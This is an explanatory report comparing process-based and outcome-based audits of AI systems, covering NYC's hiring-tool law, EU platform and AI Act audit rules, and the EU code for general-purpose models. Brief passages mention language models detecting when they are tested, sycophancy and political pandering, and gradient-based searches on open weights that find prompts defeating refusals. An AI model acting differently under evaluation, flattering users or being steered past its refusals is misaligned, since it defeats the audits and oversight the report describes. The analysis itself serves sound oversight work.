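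Like process audits, audits that measure outcomes can give false reassurance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites research on audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. These audits measure outcomes, but the research found that one might satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely.

Brundage and colleagues propose making audit-washing harder by requiring each report to state its scope, its level of assurance and the assumptions behind its conclusions. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards for AI audits, because a fixed standard can become inadequate within a year. Both ideas would help careful readers, but many customers will probably notice only that the company passed an audit.

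### Models that outsiders never see

A company can also cause harm with a model it never sells, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Critics of process audits can accept this and still insist on testing. The example shows that auditors need access to a company's unreleased models, but not that they should accept good controls instead of tests. Once auditors know such a model exists, they can test it, as Brundage and colleagues expect.

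This answer is less convincing when a model is still changing. Gomez and colleagues warn that model audits may be infeasible for unreleased models that a company revises rapidly, because the results could be out of date before the auditors finish. Controls such as restricted internet access and a clear rule for stopping a test may then be among the few things an auditor can usefully check. They can limit the damage if the model behaves badly, though they don't show that it behaves well.

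### Deciding which evidence to believe

Brundage and colleagues also argue that information about a company's governance helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else the company shows them. Auditors who know who wrote a document, and what they stood to gain, are more likely to notice what it leaves out. If employees describe routinely cutting corners, the auditors know where to look more closely. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they should assume the missing evidence would have been unfavorable.

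All of these are reasons for auditors to trust a company less. To trust it more because of its good governance, they would need evidence that well-governed or certified developers produce safer models, and nobody has shown this. Mökander and colleagues cite "overwhelming evidence" that a company's structures and incentives influence its technology, but they acknowledge that empirical research has yet to show whether the proposed ways of governing language models work. Both can be true, since a company's organization can matter a great deal even if nobody yet knows which arrangements make its models safer.

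Coglianese and Crum reply that mandatory planning has worked elsewhere, citing lower toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness. Defenders of certification can add that ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effects, so the lack of evidence does not show that it fails. Both points are reasonable, but an auditor cannot use either to decide how much less testing a certified developer needs.

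To test whether certification reduces failures, researchers could send the same unpublished requests to models from certified and uncertified developers, before and after certification, and compare the failure rates.

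## Proposals that center audits on what the system does

Outcome-centered audits mainly judge what a system does and its effects. They grew out of work in which researchers sent identical inputs to several companies' systems and compared the outputs, usually without the companies' help. Researchers were doing this years before a developer could earn an AI management certificate.

### Testing platforms from outside

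In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms much as researchers test employers by sending them matched résumés. One of their designs is the sock puppet audit, in which auditors write programs that pose as users. An auditor could create two accounts that differ only in the user's stated sex, run the same searches from both, and compare the job advertisements each receives. The platform doesn't have to cooperate, although Sandvig and colleagues warned that false accounts could break its terms of use and possibly the law.

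Outside tests can also lead companies to change their products. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, followed up on the 2018 study of gender classifiers. All three companies in the original study had released new versions that made fewer errors, and accuracy had improved most for darker-skinned women. Among companies outside that study, Amazon misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos about 22.5%. Publishing error rates seems to have put pressure on the companies named, but less on their competitors. However, the 2018 study had no figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved too.

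Lam and colleagues don't count such tests as conventional audits, because the testers have no formal access and depend on public scrutiny to force a change. The results are still direct evidence of the system's behavior.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur formalize outcome testing. They write f for the system and g(f) for the amount by which it exceeds a limit, so the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If an assistant may fail on at most 1% of dose requests, g(f) is its failure rate minus 1%. If a hiring tool must select men and women at similar rates, g(f) is the gap between the two rates minus the largest gap allowed.

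The auditor then needs four things:

- evidence, such as a set of requests and the system's answers
- a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict
- a tolerance, which is the risk of a wrong verdict that the auditor will accept
- a model, meaning assumptions about how the evidence arose, for example that the requests resemble those of real users

The auditor must also decide what to presume before seeing any evidence. Suppose an auditor sends 50 dose requests to an assistant that fails on 3% of them. If the auditor presumes that the assistant complies, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding it noncompliant, it takes at least three failures to overturn that presumption. The assistant has an 81% chance of producing fewer than three and passing the audit.

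If the auditor instead presumes that the assistant breaks the limit, as in the calculation that required 299 good answers, no assistant can pass a test this small.

The presumption also affects what a company will disclose. A company presumed compliant does best by disclosing as little as possible, while one that has to prove its compliance benefits from disclosing more. Cen and Alur think either presumption can be appropriate and use a presumption of compliance to set out their procedure. When a developer makes a safety claim to sell a product, a presumption of noncompliance is more suitable, since the developer made the claim and controls much of the evidence.

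Cen and Alur insist on query access mainly because records can't show which model the training produced, but they also list practical advantages. Auditors can test situations that have not yet arisen, use the same test on products with different designs, and repeat it cheaply, all without seeing trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

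They also claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, unlike the answers of human recruiters, who could hide their preferences from an auditor. This claim is too strong for current language models, because some can detect when they are being tested.

### Whether query access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. "White-box" access lets them fine-tune the model and examine its weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results, most of which is evidence about the development process.

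They object to relying on queries mainly because a system accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, then search for a prompt that defeats its refusals. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on openly available models and reusing the prompts. Fine-tuning can also bring out dangerous abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

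Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect cases in which it doesn't. Finding no trace in the model's internal activity of whether a user was liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. But a capable model probably registers a user's stated politics even if it never panders, so this test might seldom provide that evidence.

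Querying a system also doesn't reveal which part of it produced an answer. An auditor who sees an assistant refuse to give a dose can't tell whether the model refused or an output filter blocked its answer. If only the filter was blocking such answers, the failure rate could jump when the developer loosened it.

Query access is enough to estimate the failure rate for the dose claim, as long as the auditor knows what users ask. Attacks that an algorithm finds using the model's weights often look like gibberish, so they are weak evidence of how the assistant handles ordinary requests. They would matter much more if the developer claimed that nobody could get its assistant to give a dose.

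The two papers therefore disagree less than one might expect. Cen and Alur treat query access as a minimum and accept that some audits need more. They see no clear need for more than query access for a claim about selection rates if the auditor knows what the applicants are like. They also think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor a standard procedure to every system.

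Casper and colleagues put more weight on thoroughness and propose ways to protect company secrets. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, or analyze a model through software that prevents them from copying it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires companies to measure outcomes. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

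The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group.

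Local Law 144 requires a measurement but sets no minimum ratio, so it gives the auditor no criterion for judging the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.33. The audit would miss this difference in who gets interviewed.

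The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a result.

Auditors may combine data from different jobs and even different employers, which can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the first job, and 50 Black and 30 white applicants for the second. Overall, it selects both groups at the same rate, but for the first job it selects Black applicants at 0.6 times the rate of white applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

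Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors may not infer it. If the tool in the first example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, all 20 could be women. The tool might have selected none of them, for a total of 40 out of 120 women, or all of them, for a total of 60. If the men's selection rate stays at 50%, the women's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

Cen and Alur point out that the law's requirement for "statistically significant" data is also confusing. A statistically significant result can justify rejecting a presumption but can't confirm one. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair and it is, collecting more data should not produce a significant result. The law doesn't specify the presumption, and if the presumption is that the tool is fair, employers have an incentive to supply very little data.

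### What the audits and inspections found

Few employers published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues identified 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated assessment.

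Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with a missing audit is exempt or ignoring the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' explanation that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

The published results are hard to interpret because employers with worse impact ratios may have kept them private. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they examined were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they examined. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios.

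In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each ratio, as in the example of the 20 unknown applicants. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% would be.

Some audits hardly measured a tool's effects. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not measure bias in the tool.

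The city did little to catch these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Of the test calls the staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right agency.

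*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and agreed to use demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap because rejected applicants can rarely see how a tool treated other people.

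Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that it has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

### Arguments over measuring outcomes

Local Law 144's record is poor evidence against outcome-centered audits in general, because audits under the law lacked several of their usual advantages. An auditor who tests a system directly has to trust the developer on little except whether the tested system is the one in use. In New York, auditors mostly relied on historical data from employers and vendors. A shared test lets customers compare products, but New York's auditors used different data and calculated the impact ratio differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

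The remaining advantage of testing behavior is that selection rates and failure rates are much closer to what people care about than policies or meeting minutes are, because good documentation does not help an applicant rejected by a discriminatory tool.

Critics object that companies can game the tests. A developer might train its model on the auditor's requests, which is one reason to keep them unpublished. Gerchick and colleagues discuss "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most flattering result. To prevent this, someone independent has to choose the data and explain how they chose it.

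Measurements also cover only what someone decided to measure, as do process audits. Auditors can add more measurements, but Cen and Alur warn that errors accumulate when auditors test many criteria. If an auditor checks 20 independent limits, with a 5% risk of wrongly finding a violation on each, a system that only just meets all 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can require stronger evidence of a violation on each test, but would then need more data to catch real violations.

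Outcome audits can find harm too late. For example, an auditor who uses historical data from a hiring tool learns about discrimination only after the tool has rejected people. The auditor can avoid this by querying the tool before release, but then has to invent applicants who resemble real ones.

A bad result also doesn't show what caused it. An employer can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.6 whether to change the training data, the scoring or the threshold. Casper and colleagues add that training a model on the examples it got wrong may leave the cause in place. However, a company that knows its error rates can look for the cause in its own records, and the makers of the gender classifiers did improve them.

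### The room left for process evidence

Cen and Alur would use process evidence to answer questions that queries can't, such as whether a developer followed good practice and what it intended, which often matters in law. They also think making developers disclose how they collect and clean data can encourage better habits. Gerchick and colleagues want each bias audit to state the tool's version, the date of its first use and the period its data covers. Without such records, a reader can't tell whether a year-to-year change in the ratio reflects a different tool or different applicants.

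Casper and colleagues go further and want auditors to use the developer's methods and internal test results to decide what to test. If a developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to rate answers, for example, an auditor could look for biases that group might have introduced. They especially recommend complementing the developer's tests instead of repeating them. But an auditor who skips a subject because the developer has already tested it is relying on the developer's results, and should first check a sample of them.

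None of these proposals includes a smaller test as a reward for good records. Cen and Alur's framework could allow one, though, through the assumptions that make up the auditor's model. If an auditor could assume that an assistant treats all medicines alike, requests about a few would be evidence about the rest. Refusal examples that covered every medicine evenly would make the assumption more plausible, but the auditor would still have to ask about many different medicines to find out whether it was true.

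## How laws and public schemes combine the two

Lawmakers have had to decide when an outside auditor may accept evidence about a company's processes and when they must test the system itself. The EU has written some of the most detailed rules. Its rules for auditing large internet platforms apply the idea of audit risk, from finance, to algorithms.

### The EU's rules for platform audits

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must carry out the yearly platform audits under the Digital Services Act. Auditors must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance about each of the platform's legal obligations. They must analyze the audit risk for each obligation before they start testing, and update the analysis as they find new evidence.

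The regulation adapts the financial terms:

- Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion about whether the platform complies.
- Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the rule because of the nature of its service, the way people use it, or the rule itself. For example, a video app popular with children has a high inherent risk of failing to protect them.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's internal controls do not prevent a misstatement, or find and correct it in time.
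- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement.

A "misstatement" is an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform gives the auditor, including any test environment. In a financial audit, inherent risk, control risk and detection risk all concern errors in the accounts. Under the regulation, inherent risk concerns breaking the law, but control risk and detection risk concern misinforming the auditor. A platform that truthfully reports that it profiles children for advertising is therefore breaking the law without making a misstatement. An auditor can avoid this problem by treating control risk as the risk that controls fail to stop a violation. That reading fits the regulation's definition of internal controls as measures to monitor and ensure compliance.

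Article 10 then requires three types of work:

1. For every obligation, auditors must test the platform's internal controls and analyze information about them.
2. For every obligation, they must also use "substantive analytical procedures" to assess whether the platform complies, including through its algorithms.
3. They must test compliance directly, including by testing algorithms, where they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

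Doubts can arise from the auditor's own judgment of the controls, from outside reports or from events during the audit.

Unlike a financial auditor, a platform auditor must always test the controls but may never have to test an algorithm. The auditor must also perform analytical procedures, but these don't have to examine behavior, because the regulation defines them as any method of assessing information to infer risk or compliance. An auditor could meet the definition by counting prohibited ads in a platform's logs or by reading a description of how the platform selects ads.

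Suppose a very large platform offered the assistant in the medication-dose case and had a legal duty to ensure that it gave individual doses in fewer than 1 in 100 relevant requests. The auditor would have to test controls such as the refusal training and the release gate. If those tests left no doubts, the auditor could choose not to send the assistant any requests. Under the PCAOB's formula, an auditor with no other substantive tests would need 69 clean answers, even with the best controls in the PCAOB's table. The platform auditor could make up for the lack of test requests by reading a random sample of logged answers, but not by reading policies.

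Auditors may soon face similar cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to make platforms' risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI systems in very large platforms. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most widely used AI models, can still investigate these systems itself.

The preamble to the audit regulation recommends that auditors examining language-model applications, such as chat functions, first assess the platform's controls and use the strength of those controls to help choose their tests. This is very close to controls reliance. But the preamble also recommends that audits of algorithms include tests, such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or trying to make the system fail. A preamble can help courts interpret an EU law but cannot create a duty by itself, so an auditor who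 has no doubts could probably skip these tests.

One of the regulation's more useful requirements is that auditors compare how a platform dealt with a risk to society before and after it introduced a measure to reduce that risk. Applied to refusal training, this comparison could show the failure rate with and without the training, which is the evidence a developer needs to earn credit for a control. However, auditors have to run their own tests only if they have doubts or think tests are necessary, so they might base the comparison on the platform's figures.

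### What the first platform auditors did

Solarova and colleagues compared the public reports on four platforms for August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another, KPMG, audited TikTok. The study looked at three rules: platforms must give users control over recommendations, must not show ads based on profiling to people they know to be minors, and must not target ads using sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

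| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could find and change the settings | Could not get enough evidence about the settings' effect over the whole period |
| Ads to minors | Reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or figures | Judged who was a minor by stated age | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a European Commission investigation |
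| Ads using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

The clearest behavioral tests in the table are EY's comparison of YouTube recommendations and KPMG's test of forbidden keywords, though both were limited. EY concluded that the settings influenced the recommendations but did not report by how much. KPMG's test could show that TikTok blocked certain words, but not whether advertisers could reach the same people another way, such as by targeting behavior associated with an illness.

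Audits differed even when the same firm did them. EY tested the effect of YouTube's recommendation settings, but for Facebook and Instagram it tested only whether the settings were available. Differences between the audits' conclusions therefore reflect both the platforms and the auditors' choice of method.

Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG had acknowledged the limits of its assessment, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion means the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance is supposed to explain why. If KPMG's only reason was a lack of evidence, it should not have given a negative conclusion. Doing so would also discourage other auditors from admitting what they could not test.

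Platforms' own explanations of their recommendations may be poor evidence too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who used such explanations to check the recommendation system would have wrongly attributed those recommendations to comments.

In the auditors' defense, the regulation let them work this way. It makes tests of algorithms conditional and directs auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Auditors may criticize a benchmark in their comments and still find that the platform complies. If Meta's benchmark for identifying minors was the age users stated, EY had some basis for accepting it, although it could have questioned whether stated age was good enough.

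The public reports also leave out confidential annexes, which may describe further testing. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge this and note that auditors might see the limitations differently. Their study covers only the first year of audits, so it can't show whether auditors tested more in later years.

### Testing ads shown to minors

As an alternative, Solarova and colleagues outline a sock puppet audit of the ban on profiling minors for ads. The auditor creates two groups of simulated users, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The groups have the same mix of genders, EU locations and interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness. Each user first searches for and watches videos about an assigned interest. The users then spend up to an hour a day on the platform for, for example, 20 days, while the auditor records how many ads match their interests. If the simulated minors do not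 see significantly fewer matching ads than the simulated adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

With this test, an auditor can track what the platform does for weeks, which is an advantage over checking a settings page once. But the decision rule is flawed. Suppose that ads chosen without profiling would match a user's interest 10% of the time. If 40 of 100 ads shown to adults match and 20 of 100 shown to minors do, the difference is statistically significant and the platform passes, even though minors see twice as many matching ads as they would without profiling. The rule can also fail a compliant platform. If the platform profiles adults slightly and minors not at all, the figures might be 15 and 10 in 100. That difference isn't significant, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the platform profiles minors.

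It would be better to compare minors with different interests. If the platform isn't profiling them, minors who have watched gaming videos should see gaming ads about as often as minors who have watched fitness videos do. While counting ads, the auditor should have both groups watch the same new videos, because a platform may legally choose an ad to suit the video being watched.

Even this version would cover only accounts that state a minor's age. To learn about children who claim to be adults, the auditor would need to know what information the platform has about users' real ages, which is partly process evidence. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that sock puppet audits are technically demanding, their simulated users behave unnaturally, and their results are often hard to reproduce. They want such audits to supplement conventional ones, which can cover matters such as security and governance.

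### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two main groups of these systems: those for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and biometric identification, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

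For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does this assessment itself under Annex VI of the Act. It must assess its quality management system once, including its plans for monitoring the product after sale, but no outside body checks the result. A company could therefore approve its own hiring tool, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit. Providers of biometric systems may also assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise they must use Annex VII, which involves a "notified body", an outside organization that a government has authorized to assess products.

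The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body these tasks:

1. It assesses the provider's quality management system, including the procedures for design, development and testing.
2. It examines the technical documentation for the AI system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data.
3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
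4. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically, and may run additional tests of the AI system.

In the terms that Lam and colleagues use, this is indirect verification with direct assessment as a fallback. A notified body that finds the provider's tests adequate does not have to test the system itself. This exemption depends on the quality of the tests rather than the provider's management, so a well-run company with a poor test suite should still face outside testing.

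Annex VII's rule is sensible if the notified body can recognize poor tests. The body would easily notice that a suite contained only 20 requests, but it might miss that the suite left out the nicknames people use for medicines. If it runs its own tests only when it is dissatisfied with the provider's, it will probably miss problems that neither of them has thought of. Annex VII would be stronger if it always required a small independent test.

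Annex VII also lets the notified body request access to the trained model, including its weights, only when it needs that access to assess the system and has exhausted all other reasonable means. If this restriction also applies to queries, the EU treats query access as a last resort, although Cen and Alur would require it first.

Good test results can't compensate for every fault in the process. If a system's training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The Act treats proper training data as a requirement in its own right, as well as evidence about how the system will behave.

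### The dispute over AI in regulated products

For AI in products such as medical devices, the original Act relied on the assessment procedures in existing product laws. It also required the notified body to review test data and to run tests if dissatisfied, but it did not add the review of the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, thought this omission was a serious gap. They argue that inspecting a system once is inconclusive if nobody can fully explain its behavior or if it keeps learning, so assessors must also consider how the provider deals with unexpected changes.

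In 2025, the European Commission proposed to close this gap by adding a review of the quality management system, but the proposal would also have removed the rules on examining and testing the AI system itself. Some product laws let manufacturers qualify through quality assurance alone. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could have approved the AI in those products by reviewing only the organization. This would have been much more lenient than controls reliance in finance, which always requires some substantive testing.

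The European Parliament and Council rejected that exchange. The version they adopted in July 2026 adds the review of the quality management system and continues to require the notified body to test when it is dissatisfied. A manufacturer can still avoid an outside assessment if the relevant product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied official standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

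The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Little evidence will therefore be available for some time about how often notified bodies are dissatisfied, or what tests they then run.

The assistant in the medication-dose case probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since its developer doesn't intend it to give individual doses. If the developer sold a version that calculated doses for patients, that version would probably be a medical device and need to be assessed by a notified body.

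### Models similar to an earlier one

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. Developers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its chapter on safety and security, and they assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

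Companies that sign this chapter agree to evaluate their models for "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Before release, they must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behavior. They can reuse parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but the code doesn't let them skip parts because they have good governance.

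Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company can release a model without an outside evaluation if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if it has shown that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already accepted as safe.

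A model that qualifies as similarly safe also needs less outside scrutiny after release. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but they don't have to do this for a similarly safe model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model.

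The company must justify the comparison in the report it sends to the AI Office. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the comparison depends on benchmark scores and on characteristics such as the model's architecture. The evidence therefore combines test results with facts about how the company built the model. A company doesn't qualify by holding a certificate or having a careful safety committee.

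This exception is a reasonable way to avoid retesting nearly identical models, but similar construction is only limited evidence of similar behavior. Models that Chang and colleagues trained on the same data sometimes differed considerably in how often they refused harmful requests, and their weaknesses were most alike when they also shared a base model. The exception is therefore easier to defend for a light revision of a tested model than for one retrained from scratch.

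Even a small revision can change behavior that the benchmarks don't measure. For example, a comparison based on OpenAI's release tests could have made the sycophantic GPT-4o update look as safe as the version it replaced. Companies should therefore use benchmarks that are sensitive to the particular risk and run some new tests of whatever they changed.

The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is harder to justify as a matter of evidence, because a shortage of evaluators does not make a model safer. It may still be necessary in practice while few organizations can do this work.

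The AI Office can check some of the evidence itself. For each relevant evaluation, the company's report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples help a reader understand what a test involved, but are too few to check its grading. If the company had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, five random examples would have a 41% chance of including at least one wrongly graded answer.

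Under the code, process evidence could count for more later. If a company can show that a more efficient method produces safety outcomes at least as good, the drafters want others to consider adopting it. A developer could in principle use this to argue for fewer tests, but it would first have to demonstrate those outcomes.

### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary framework that combines process checks with technical tests. A company answers questions about its practices under 11 principles, including transparency, accountability and human oversight, and supplies supporting documents. The original software also tests models for fairness, explainability and robustness. It was suited to conventional models that classify or predict, and Singapore later released a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing language models.

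In AI Verify, good answers to the process questions don't reduce the amount of technical testing. But the original software has technical tests for only three of the 11 principles, so evidence on the other eight comes only from process checks. AI Verify also sets no pass mark. A company could report careful procedures and a poor fairness result, and customers would have to decide which mattered more. If the company publishes both, customers learn more than they would from a single certificate that combines them.

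### What leads to outside testing

None of these schemes has a rule like the audit risk formula, under which better controls gradually reduce the size of a sample. Where evidence about a company's process or its own tests matters, it mostly affects whether an outsider tests the system at all.

| Scheme | When an outsider must test the system | Whether good process can reduce outside testing |
|---|---|---|
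| EU platform audits | When the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary | Yes, possibly to nothing |
| AI Act, Annex VI | Never before sale | There is no outside testing to reduce |
| AI Act, Annex VII | When the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests | Good tests by the provider can remove the need, but good management alone should not |
| AI Act, regulated products | As under Annex VII, if the product needs an outside assessment | As under Annex VII; applying official standards can sometimes remove the outside assessment |
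| EU code for general-purpose models | Before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an accepted one or no suitable evaluator is available | Not through good governance, but similarity to an accepted model can remove the need |
| AI Verify | Never, because the scheme is voluntary | No; process checks and technical tests are separate |
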